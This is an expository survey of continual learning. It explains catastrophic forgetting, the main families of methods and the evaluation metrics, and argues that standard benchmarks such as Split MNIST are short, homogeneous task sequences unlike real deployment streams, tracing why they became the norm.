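# Continual learning on short, similar task sequences and on the long, changing streams of real deployment

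## What continual learning is and how it is tested

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. A stream is non-stationary if the distribution behind its data changes over time. Learning incrementally means that new learning should add to earlier learning without overwriting it.

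Ordinary training avoids the issue by shuffling the dataset and running it through the model many times in small batches, so that each batch is a random sample of the whole ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). A continual learner receives its data in one order and can return to earlier items only through what it has kept in its weights, its context or a separate memory. A system that carries information forward in any of these ways is called stateful. The practical motive for continual learning is the cost of retraining. Training only on new data damages the model, so companies periodically retrain from scratch on everything, as van de Ven and colleagues note.

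The running example is a toy problem called Split MNIST. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The experimenter presents the ten digits two at a time, starting with zeros and ones, then twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. The *stream* is all of these images in the order the model receives them. Each pair of digits is a *task*, and the decision to divide the stream there is the *task cut*. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) stress in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a stream doesn't come divided into tasks, so somebody has to choose them. A stream built by presenting separate tasks one after another is a *task sequence*. Farquhar and Gal (2018) use a formal version in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, where the dataset splits into disjoint subsets $D_1, \dots,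 D_T$. The data within each subset are i.i.d., and the distribution jumps at each boundary.

To describe both abrupt and gradual changes in a stream, van de Ven and colleagues treat each item as a draw from a mixture of tasks, $\sum_t \pi_t D_t$, where the weights $\pi_t$ vary along the stream. In Split MNIST, the current pair of digits has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. If the weights instead shift gradually from one pair to the next, there are no clear boundaries between tasks. If the weight on an earlier pair, such as zeros and ones, rises again later, this is called *recurrence*.

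### Why a network forgets

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights slightly after each batch of training examples. The training procedure computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and moves each weight in the direction that would lower the loss.

Suppose the digit network has learned to separate zeros from ones well and now trains on twos and threes. The procedure computes the loss only on these new images, so the loss doesn't penalize changes that make the network worse at recognizing zeros. Because the network uses the same weights for all the digits, training gradually moves them away from the values that worked for the first pair. If the network has one output per digit, training also steadily pushes down the outputs for zero and one, regardless of the image, because the right answer during this stage is always two or three.

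Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that the damage to older tasks was severe, and the name "catastrophic forgetting" dates from then. Early researchers had hoped it would be mild, because the effects of many small updates on older tasks might cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples alternate and both contribute to every update, so lack of capacity is not the cause. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained one network on twenty tasks, each consisting of digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, accuracy was 0.83 when all the tasks were shuffled together and 0.53 when they came in sequence. Five passes over each task raised the shuffled figure to 0.89 but lowered the sequential one to 0.43, so training longer on each task made the forgetting worse.

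Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier data after training on later data. A model also needs *plasticity*, the ability to learn new data, which conflicts with preventing forgetting. For example, freezing all of a network's weights prevents forgetting but also stops it from learning. Plasticity can also decline over a long stream of data, which is called loss of plasticity.

Even a learner with neither problem might perform worse than one trained on all the data at once. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell odd from even on clean digits, then small from large on noisy ones, and tested whether it could tell odd from even on noisy digits. To rule out forgetting, they froze a copy of the network after each task and fitted a simple classifier to the combined features of all the copies. This did better than plain sequential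 training but worse than training on both tasks at once. They found the same gap after splitting image datasets at random into four chunks, so that the data distribution never changed. They attribute the gap to useful features that a network learns only when the data are present together. The frozen copies only approximate an ideal learner because they cannot merge what each has learned, though a separate check suggested that this matters little.

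Plain sequential training is the usual lower reference point, and joint training on all the data is the usual upper one. A third reference point is the model without any adaptation. An adapting model has *collapsed* if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model.

### Four families of methods

Replay mixes older examples, stored or generated, into the new training data and minimises the sum of the two losses, $\ell_{\text{current}} + \ell_{\text{replay}}$. While the digit network learns twos and threes, it still gets some zeros and ones, so errors on those digits also add to the loss. Hess and colleagues' results suggest that replay also restores part of the benefit of training on all the data together. Replay requires storage and extra computation, and privacy rules may forbid keeping old data.

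Another approach leaves the old data behind and penalises changes to the weights that mattered for it. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, training on task B minimises

$$\ell_{\text{current}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k} F_k\,(w_k - a_k)^2 .$$

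The first term is the loss on B alone. In the second, $w_k$ is the current value of weight $k$, $a_k$ is its value at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_k$, taken from the Fisher information matrix, estimates how steeply the loss on A rises when that weight changes, so the penalty for changing a weight is larger when the weight matters more to A. Huszár (2017) argued in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that with more than two tasks the penalties lack a good justification and may count data from earlier tasks twice, a flaw that a two-task experiment cannot reveal.

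Distillation protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) first runs the new images through the old network and records its responses for the old tasks. It then trains the network on the new labels while keeping those responses as they were. This needs no old data, but the new images have to exercise the old skill. Images of twos and threes may do that tolerably for a classifier of zeros and ones, though in general there is no guarantee that new images will.

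Finally, a method can give each task its own parameters. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that add a branch for each task and freeze the old ones, networks that use masks to reserve a fixed part for each task, and separate copies of the network. Later training can't change frozen parameters, so what they store isn't forgotten. But growing networks tend to get larger in proportion to the number of tasks, and most of these methods must be told which task an input belongs to in order to make a prediction.

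### What the model has to answer

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings by what the model is told at test time and what it must infer. Suppose a model learns the ten digits in pairs, starting with zero and one, and is then tested on an image of a three. In *task-incremental* learning, the model is told that the image comes from the second pair and only has to choose between two and three. In *domain-incremental* learning, the kind of question stays the same while the inputs change, so the model must classify the digit as even or odd without being told which pair it comes from. In *class-incremental* learning, the model must choose among all ten digits, including digits from different pairs, which it never trained on together. Many papers call the task-incremental setting "multi-head", because each task has its own output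 layer, and the class-incremental setting "single-head".

These are their final accuracies on Split MNIST, in percent:

| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per digit | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
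| Separate small network per task | 99.57 | – | – |
| Joint | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |

Although the data and the basic network are the same across each row, elastic weight consolidation goes from nearly perfect to nearly useless. The 19.89% in the top row is about what a network would score if it got only the last pair right. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that the penalty and distillation methods do so badly here because preserving "zero versus one" while learning "two versus three" never teaches the network to tell a one from a two. Replay, by contrast, trains the network on ones and twos together.

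The high accuracies in the task-incremental column should be read with some caution. Training a separate small network for each pair reaches 99.57% without any continual learning, and elastic weight consolidation and replay both score lower. Forgetting is easy to avoid in this setting, so the more meaningful test is whether learning one task improves performance on others.

### Scoring a run

Most of the field's measures come from a single table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the model on every task each time it finishes one, and write $R_{i,j}$ for its accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, and $b_j$ for the accuracy of the untrained network on task $j$, they define

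$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} (R_{T,j} - R_{j,j})$$

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T} (R_{j-1,j} - b_j).$$

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and a large negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the head start on a task before any training on it. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task before the final stage:

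$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \Big(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\Big).$$

Here is an invented example with three digit pairs and the even-or-odd question, so an untrained network scores about 0.50.

| | Test on 0/1 | Test on 2/3 | Test on 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 0/1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| After 2/3 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| After 4/5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 ≈ 0.82. Backward transfer is the average difference between that row and the diagonal, (0.70 − 0.90) and (0.80 − 0.92), which gives −0.16. Forward transfer uses the entries just above the diagonal, and the average of (0.55 − 0.50) and (0.60 − 0.50) is 0.075. Forgetting is the average of (0.94 − 0.70) and (0.92 − 0.80), or 0.18. It is larger than the backward-transfer loss because accuracy on the first pair rose to 0.94 during the second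 task, a gain that is not included in backward transfer.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different metrics. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a test built on real-world photographs, defines backward transfer as the average of the entries below the diagonal. That gives 0.81 on this table, where the earlier formula gave −0.16. All of these figures also depend on how the data is divided into tasks, as Korte and colleagues point out, because the rows and columns of $R$ are tasks.

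*Online accuracy* needs no tasks. The model predicts each new item, the experimenter checks the answer, and only then does the model learn from it. The score is the share of correct predictions over the stream:

$$\text{online accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_{t-1}(x_t) = y_t],$$

where $f_{t-1}$ is the model after the first $t-1$ items. *The CLEAR Benchmark* has a coarser version, which tests on the next period's data before training on it.

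The two approaches can rank models very differently. Imagine two tasks of equal length. One model picks up each task almost at once and then loses the previous one entirely, and another masters the first task and never learns the second. Both finish with an average accuracy of 50%. Online accuracy puts the forgetful model near 100% and the rigid one near 50%, since nobody asks about the first task again. Retention earns credit under this measure only if old material comes back. (Confusingly, "online continual learning" usually refers to something else, namely training that uses each example only once.)

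### What "short" and "homogeneous" mean

A stream can be short in three ways: it can have few tasks, little data or little elapsed time. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato complained in 2017 that most work used few tasks with many examples each, and trained on those examples several times. Their own rotated-digit sequence has twenty tasks of 1,000 images each, which is four times as many tasks as Split MNIST but a third as much data. Repeated training on the same data does not lengthen a stream. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias trained on each digit pair for 2,000 batches of 128 images, or roughly twenty passes over the same 12,000 images. The order of the digit pairs does not correspond to any dates. Korte and colleagues observe that when data do have dates, a "temporal shift" may span a month or a decade.

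"Homogeneous" also covers several properties. In *Continual learning for predictive maintenance*, a review about forecasting when machines need repair, Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues (2023) describe two conditions that most benchmarks assume. The first is balance, meaning that any two tasks $t$ and $t'$ have similar numbers of examples ($|D^{(t)}| \approx |D^{(t')}|$) and similar numbers of classes. The second is disjointness, meaning that no class appears in more than one task. Split MNIST meets both. Disjointness excludes the recurring, seasonal change that the review describes in machinery, because a class never returns once its task is over. Farquhar and Gal likewise list overlapping classes, continuous change and very long sequences among what common practice leaves out.

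Neither condition restricts where the data come from, but in Split MNIST all the images come from one collection and have the same size and format. Permuted MNIST, another common test, rearranges the pixels of every image in a task in the same way, and uses a new rearrangement for each task. It breaks the disjointness condition because all ten digits appear in every task, but its images are just as uniform in source, size and format. A *homogeneous sequence* is one whose tasks share a source, size and format and differ in one controlled respect, such as the classes or a transformation of the images.

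The length of a task sequence and the similarity of its tasks vary independently. Twenty rotations of the same digits make a longer sequence than Split MNIST without adding much variety. Some experiments use just two tasks, handwritten digits and then photographed house numbers, but draw them from different data sources.

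## How long and how varied the published test streams are

A common complaint about continual learning research is that it tests methods on a few short, similar tasks. Hurtado and colleagues describe its benchmarks as mainly synthetic and often just random splits of known datasets. In *NEVIS'22*, Bornschein, Galashov and colleagues (2022) go further and call them very small, very homogeneous and hand-picked, though they were introducing a rival benchmark. The most widely used benchmarks support some parts of the complaint better than others.

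In the table below, CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. TRACE is a set of tasks for language models, and LIBERO is a set of manipulation tasks for robots. Both are from 2023.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Source of data | What differs between tasks | What recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 5 | One collection of handwritten digits | The pair of digits | Nothing |
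| Permuted MNIST | Any number | The same digits | The arrangement of the pixels | All ten digits, rearranged each time |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 2 to 50, often 10 or 20 | One collection of photographs | The classes | Nothing |
| Four text tasks | 4 | Four text-classification datasets | The kind of text and the labels | Topic classification (three tasks) |
| Fifteen text tasks | 15 | The same four datasets and eleven more | The kind of text, the labels and the question | Several kinds of question, such as sentiment |
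| TRACE | 8 | Eight datasets | The subject, the language and the kind of answer | Arithmetic problems (two tasks) |
| LIBERO | 10 in the "Goal" suite | Robot manipulation | Objects, layout or goal, depending on the suite | Whatever the suite holds fixed |

The complaint that published test streams contain few tasks is fair. Only Permuted MNIST has no natural limit on the number of tasks, since an experimenter can always make another by rearranging the pixels again.

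None of these benchmarks repeats an old task unchanged, but the text sequences do return to old kinds of question. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) labels three of the four text tasks as topic classification (news, Wikipedia articles and Yahoo questions) and the fourth, Amazon reviews, as sentiment analysis. The fifteen-task sequence has four sentiment tasks. *Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023), which assembled that sequence, treats Amazon and Yelp reviews as a pair of similar tasks in a separate experiment on transfer, and does the same with two sets of film reviews. Training on the second task in such a pair probably refreshes what the model learned from the first. If so, a good retention score on this sequence is partly due to accidental rehearsal.

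### How similar the tasks are

Permuted MNIST is a homogeneous sequence by the definition given earlier, but its tasks differ drastically in how the pixels are arranged. In the first task, a weight that responds to ink at the centre of the image helps to recognise some digits. In the second, the same pixel shows some other part of the digit, so the old weight is of little use. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2019) describes the tasks as having the same labels and different input structures. Split MNIST is closer to the reverse, with new labels in every task but much the same strokes and curves.

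The tasks in Permuted MNIST are nearly unrelated for the network, even though they look alike to the experimenter. Every pixel arrangement is random, so no pair of tasks is systematically more closely related than any other, and all the tasks should be equally hard for a network that ignores which pixels are neighbours. A real stream could easily include both tasks that nearly repeat earlier ones and tasks that are completely new.

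Rotating the digits gives a smoother sequence. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) turns them by another 20 degrees with each of twenty tasks, so neighbouring tasks look much the same. If the steps add up, the digits have turned a full 360 degrees by the nineteenth task and are upright again. The sequence would then be one of the few in which an old task returns, apparently by accident.

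TRACE is the strongest counterexample to the criticism that the tasks are all alike. Its eight tasks include science questions, summaries of meeting transcripts, code completion, arithmetic and tasks in languages other than English. But the tasks are still very even in size, which is the kind of balance Hurtado and colleagues object to. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) follows the standard protocol of 1,000 training examples per task. Each task also arrives as one block, in a fixed order.

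### Fifteen tasks still count as long

According to Razdaibiedina and colleagues, earlier work on language models had mostly used sequences of three to five tasks. They considered longer sequences more realistic, so they added ten datasets to the five in common use to create the fifteen-task text sequence.

Three years later, researchers still treat a fifteen-task sequence as long. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "Long Sequence Benchmark", and *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its "long-sequence" setting. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) describes a stream of 19 dialogue tasks as "long horizon". For image models, *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution* (2026) labels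 a group of eight datasets "Short-Range" and a group of twenty "Long-Range". *HERD* (2026) adds 17 tasks to TRACE, for a total of 25.

A sequence with more tasks can have less data. In one standard version of the five-task text sequence, each task has 115,000 training examples, or 575,000 in all. The "long" fifteen-task sequence has about 60 classes, and its largest version uses 1,000 examples per class, for a total of about 60,000, roughly a tenth as many.

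The numbers are similar for language-model agents, which use tools. *No Reset* (2026) adapts two existing tests into continuous sessions of up to 20 and 40 tasks, which it presents as an order-of-magnitude increase. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) have tens of instances. Its designers acknowledge that some deployments users might care about are longer, but explain that longer sequences cost more, take longer to run and are harder to validate. Task counts understate length here, since a single task can involve many steps.

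### What surveys have counted

Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) carried out the closest thing the field has to an audit, in *Continual Learning*. They searched the titles of papers at four major conferences (ECCV and NeurIPS in 2022, CVPR and ICML in 2023) for the words "incremental", "continual", "forgetting", "lifelong" and "catastrophic". After discarding false matches, they picked up to 20 papers at random from each conference, 77 in total. They checked the search terms against a list of continual learning papers they had collected over several years, and 96% of the titles contained at least one term. That list reflects what they already regarded as continual learning, so the check can't show how much relevant work appears under other names, such as temporal distribution shift.

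Verwimp and colleagues recorded how much old data each paper's methods stored and how the paper dealt with computing requirements. All but three papers limited the number of stored samples, and most stored no raw samples. The three without a limit dealt with reinforcement learning, learning under a fixed computing budget, and document retrieval. More than half of all the papers never mentioned computing requirements.

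The audit is good evidence of the resources researchers assume a learner has, but not of stream length. Its table of the 77 papers has columns for stored samples, other memory use and the amount of computation, but none for the number of tasks, the amount of data or the period the data covers.

In *Online Continual Learning*, Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 approaches to learning from a stream in a single pass and listed 83 datasets. They found that split and permuted versions of MNIST and CIFAR were widely used, but they too counted datasets, not stream lengths. They include disjointness among the conditions that online continual learning typically has to meet, which bears on whether earlier material recurs in a stream.

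There does not seem to be a systematic count of stream lengths, so the best available evidence is a few comparisons and some remarks in papers about earlier work. Lou, Fu and Yu (2026), in *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts*, write that studies of class-incremental learning have largely used between 5 and 20 tasks. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares benchmarks whose sequences mostly have between 4 and 20 tasks. People who build longer benchmarks have an incentive to call existing ones short, but that incentive does not apply to the survey, which gives almost the same range.

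Lou and colleagues attribute the short task sequences to the datasets. CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes, so splitting it into 100 tasks would leave one class in each, and the model would have nothing to tell apart within a task. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has enough classes, but researchers often start from models already trained on it, which would bias the test.

### What a benchmark's name leaves open

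Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because the same benchmark name can refer to different streams. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks, including Split MNIST, Permuted MNIST, Split CIFAR-100, TRACE and LIBERO, and recorded which properties of the data and tasks each benchmark's designers specify. They chose the benchmarks as illustrations, so their findings do not show how often benchmarks across the field specify each property.

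Every benchmark's design determines whether the model receives the current task's identity and a signal when the task changes, although the designers don't always state this. They are much vaguer about what a task contains, giving the number of classes, which is a poor measure of its breadth. As Korte and colleagues point out, researchers use "task" both for telling two digits apart and for an entire instruction-tuning dataset. Only LIBERO's designers state which factors each suite varies and which it holds fixed.

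The similarity between two tasks is also hard to determine. A reader can tell from Split MNIST's description that the tasks have different labels, but not how much they overlap in other respects. The only numerical measure in the review comes from Continual World, a robot benchmark, which reports how much training on each task helps with each of the others. These numbers were measured with one particular learner and could differ with another.

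Split CIFAR-100 shows why this matters for comparisons. Researchers have run it with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, so the number of tasks ranges from 50 down to 2. If the model is given the task's identity, random guessing is 50% accurate with 2 classes per task and 2% accurate with 50. Many researchers also choose a new random grouping of classes and order of tasks for each run. One run might group whales with dolphins and seals, which are fairly hard to tell apart, while another groups them with bicycles and roses. Many papers use only random groupings, but *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* also includes a grouping based on the dataset's own broader categories and gives the two versions different names.

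Averaging over many random groupings of classes into tasks, which is common practice, largely removes the effect of any one grouping. It doesn't make results comparable if one paper uses five classes per task and another uses ten, or if only one of them gives the model the task label. Two results on "Split CIFAR-100" may therefore come from different problems. Korte and colleagues found in small experiments that the way data is divided into tasks can by itself change the measured forgetting.

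Streams differ in how abruptly the data change and in whether the learner gets the data in blocks it can revisit or in a single pass. None of the 14 benchmarks varies one of these while holding the other fixed on the same stream. So when a method does worse on a gradually changing single-pass stream than on Split MNIST, a reader can't tell which difference is responsible.

### Longer and more varied streams

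Some benchmarks use longer or more varied streams, and not all of them are recent. CTrL, a suite of image tasks from 2020, includes a sequence of 100 tasks drawn from seven datasets, in which later tasks tend to have less training data. *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (2023) also describes shorter CTrL sequences that deliberately test a partial form of recurrence by ending on an altered version of the first task, with a different background colour or shuffled labels. In reinforcement learning, *MEAL* (2025) reports a run of 100 tasks and tentatively claims it is the first of that length.

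Lou and colleagues built a dataset of 1,000 image classes and split it into as many as 301 tasks that share no classes. *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) later used the same dataset with up to 200 tasks. As with the text sequences, the number of tasks has grown much more than the amount of data. The dataset has about 190,000 images, less than three times as many as MNIST, so at 301 tasks the average task has about 630 images.

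Continual ImageNet is longer still, with thousands of tasks, each of which is to tell two ImageNet classes apart. Its tasks are about as uniform as those in Split MNIST, so it is suitable for studying the effect of length separately from that of variety.

NEVIS'22 is a long and varied stream of 106 tasks and about 8 million images. The tasks include reading characters, recognising textures and identifying scenes, and the dataset sizes span four orders of magnitude. To build the stream, Bornschein and colleagues sampled up to 90 papers a year from computer vision conferences and workshops between 1989 and 2021, and identified the datasets on which those papers tested their methods. They kept the publicly available datasets that they could treat as classification tasks, and put them in order of publication.

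Bornschein and colleagues removed repeats of a dataset within ten years but kept later ones, so ImageNet appears in 2011 and again in 2021. Researchers can therefore test whether a model learns a dataset faster the second time. Bornschein and colleagues also reversed the resource assumptions that Verwimp and colleagues found to be the norm. The learner may keep all its old data, because storage is cheap, but the computation it uses is part of its score.

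NEVIS'22 still differs considerably from a deployment stream. Its order reflects what vision researchers found interesting, and the ten-year rule determines its rate of recurrence. Each dataset arrives whole, as a separate task with a clear boundary.

In CORe50 and CLOC, more of the change comes from the way people took the pictures. CORe50 (2017) contains images of the same objects in different poses and from several recording sessions, and researchers can present them in many small batches instead of a few large tasks. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) lists it as one of the few datasets made specifically for continual learning. In CLOC (2021), a model must identify where a photograph was taken, choosing among 712 locations, and the photographs appear in chronological order. CLOC has no tasks, so the usual measure of length does not apply. Korte and colleagues note that its description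 omits how similar different parts of the stream are and how quickly the data change. Readers know less about these properties for CLOC than for Split MNIST.

Recurrence has also started to appear in the ordinary image benchmarks. *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) blends CIFAR-100 and two other image datasets so that classes the model has already seen keep reappearing among the new ones. A further experiment, on a simulated fly's sense of smell, compares streams in which none, half or all of the classes appear in more than one stage. Each stream has 50,000 samples and five stages.

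## Why short sequences of similar tasks became the standard

The short task sequence began as an experiment on human memory. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had people learn a list of pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". They then learned a second list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives. As people learned the second list, they gradually forgot the first.

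Thirty years later, psychologists were using neural networks as models of memory, and McCloskey and Cohen (1989) tried a similar test on them. French (1999) recounts the results in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. One network learned 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, and then 17 sums involving the number two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero after fifteen. A closer imitation of the 1959 experiment produced the same abrupt loss. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, also used a standard memory procedure, presenting items one after another and then testing retention, and found rapid forgetting.

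These researchers expected new learning to do some damage to old learning and wanted to know how much, and two lists were enough to answer that. Training in sequence was also a step towards realism. Children learning to read meet different words at different times, whereas the models of reading in those years had the whole vocabulary available throughout training.

Some findings from this period matter for real streams but are not reflected in later benchmarks. When McRae and Hetherington pretrained a network on a random sample from a highly structured domain, its later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn its first list. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the list very quickly, although French notes that later work found cases where they could not. Quick relearning is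 valuable in a stream where old material comes back, but the table of accuracies that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017 does not include it.

### From two tasks to twenty

Forgetting received little attention in the early years of the deep learning revival, which began around 2006. Srivastava and colleagues brought the subject back in 2013 with an experiment on a single pair of tasks. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues objected in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) that one pair could not show whether a result held for other kinds of pair, so they used three. One pair used MNIST digits with the pixels arranged in two different ways, another used positive and negative Amazon reviews from two product categories, and the last combined Amazon reviews with digits.

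Goodfellow and colleagues rearranged the pixels, a task that later became Permuted MNIST, to test whether a network would reuse its concept of a pen stroke when the pixels changed places. A Spanish speaker learning Italian can similarly attach new words to familiar ideas such as verb conjugation. The network apparently did not reuse the concept. Its first-layer features looked much the same before and after the second task, which suggested that the higher layers had adapted to the new arrangement instead. The ranking of the activation functions they compared (the formulas that turn a unit's input into its output) also changed from one task pair to another, which was an early reason not to rely on one kind of pair.

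Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the permuted digits for a different reason when they introduced elastic weight consolidation. The permuted tasks are all equally hard, so if performance falls as tasks are added, it cannot be because the later ones are harder. Earlier attempts had worked reasonably well on at most two permutations, so adding more was a natural way to show progress.

The same paper's second experiment looks much more like deployment. An agent learned ten Atari games in random order, and each game could come back several times. The agent had to infer from the screen which game it was playing. On a scale where 10 means at least human level on every game, ordinary training never got above 1, while elastic weight consolidation let the agent learn several games. Giving the agent the name of the game improved the score only modestly.

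Other researchers mostly adopted the digit tasks. Farquhar and Gal listed nine papers that used Permuted MNIST by early 2019, including the one by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) still used permuted and rotated digits to replicate elastic weight consolidation, in a paper with the same title as the original.

Three more papers in 2017 supplied most of the other standard tests. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced Split MNIST along with synaptic intelligence, a method that estimates each weight's importance continuously during training and penalises changes to the important ones. In their version, each pair of digits had its own outputs, so the test measured whether one network could retain several small skills when told which one to use. iCaRL, by Rebuffi and colleagues, addressed how a single classifier can keep adding classes while storing only a limited number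 of old images. It combines distillation with replay of carefully chosen examples, and its tests on CIFAR-100 helped make class-incremental learning a standard setting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced gradient episodic memory, which blocks updates that would conflict with stored examples. They wanted to measure transfer between tasks as well as forgetting, so they used more tasks and let the model see each example only once.

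Each of these designs suited a fairly narrow question, but researchers then used them as general tests of continual learning. Farquhar and Gal argue that the problems began with this broader use. They consider the permuted digits suitable for studying whether a network remaps its concepts, but not for representing a changing world.

### The reasons researchers give

The most common defence of separate tasks is that they isolate forgetting. Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), mostly uses sequences in which the data are stationary within each task. Lesort calls this a clear limitation, but it means the experimenter knows exactly when the model will start to forget. Full labels keep the difficulty of learning from sparse labels out of the experiment. Simple images help in a similar way, because if a model can barely learn a dataset in ordinary training, its failure on a sequence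 reveals little about forgetting.

Lesort also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and CORe50 but left them out because the results were too unstable to support a conclusion. If other researchers did the same, published papers cover fewer hard streams than researchers have tried.

Convenience is another stated reason. *Continual Learning for Robotics* says that researchers divide a stream into tasks "for convenience", and Farquhar and Gal think that researchers who stop at two tasks do so mostly for the same reason. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) cites the cost of longer sequences. A careful comparison can require a lot of training even with two tasks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained 600 networks to test eight combinations of training method and activation function, each with 25 random settings, on three task pairs. Replacing each pair with a sequence of twenty tasks of the same size would have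 required roughly ten times as much training.

The best-documented reason these benchmarks have persisted is that researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. Farquhar and Gal wrote that the reviewing process made authors feel compelled to repeat the incomplete evaluations in older papers. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) similarly complained that researchers routinely neglected the effects of task order and of overlap between tasks because they wanted to keep their results comparable.

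Lesort describes what seems to be the opposite pressure from reviewers. Reviewers who saw experiments on MNIST often asked for harder datasets, when in Lesort's view they should have asked for stronger baselines. But an author can satisfy both kinds of pressure by splitting a harder image dataset into the same kind of sequence. Farquhar and Gal observed this pattern, in which the datasets became harder while the flawed experimental set-ups stayed the same.

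In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and colleagues found that machine learning research communities increasingly concentrated on a small number of datasets, many of them created for other purposes. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani and colleagues showed that the choice of benchmark tasks can change which method ranks first. Neither study examined continual learning, but they make it plausible that researchers could keep using a benchmark out of habit, and that this would affect which methods looked good.

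Storage limits and privacy rules differ from the other reasons because they are part of the motive for continual learning itself. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that replay was impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored memories would grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Farquhar and Gal give the example of a hospital that trains a diagnostic system on its own patients and passes it to a second hospital, but may not share the patient data. *Continual Learning for Robotics* mentions the right to erasure in European data protection law.

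These limits explain why a typical benchmark presents each task once and then takes it away, but not why the sequence is short. The storage argument is weakest for short sequences of small images. At one byte per pixel, all 60,000 MNIST training images take up about 47 megabytes, so nobody needs to discard them to save space. The privacy argument is stronger because it does not depend on the amount of data, but it applies only where such restrictions exist. Lesort warns against "false prohibition", since storing raw data often helps and an application may well allow it. Restricting storage nevertheless became customary, and nearly all the papers in the 77-paper audit described earlier limited how many old samples a method could store.

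### Reasons that have to be inferred

A shortage of dated, labelled data probably mattered at the start. *Continual Learning for Robotics* attributes the field's slow development partly to the cost of labels, along with limited computing power and the need to design features by hand for each problem. It does not use this to explain why benchmarks were short, but the timing is consistent with that explanation, since CLOC and CLEAR, which use photographs in chronological order, appeared in 2021 and 2022, several years after the standard tests. The shortage is a weaker explanation for what researchers have done since then.

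The standard tests are also easy to reproduce. Anyone with MNIST and the same list of random numbers can rebuild Permuted MNIST exactly. Lesort names reproducible results as one of the three most important aims of continual learning research, but does not give them as a reason for keeping sequences short.

Network design may have encouraged similar tasks too, because an ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Two versions of MNIST fit the same network without changes. To train one network on both reviews and digits, Goodfellow and colleagues had to compress each review's 5,000 features to 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and keep only two of the ten digits so that both tasks had two possible answers.

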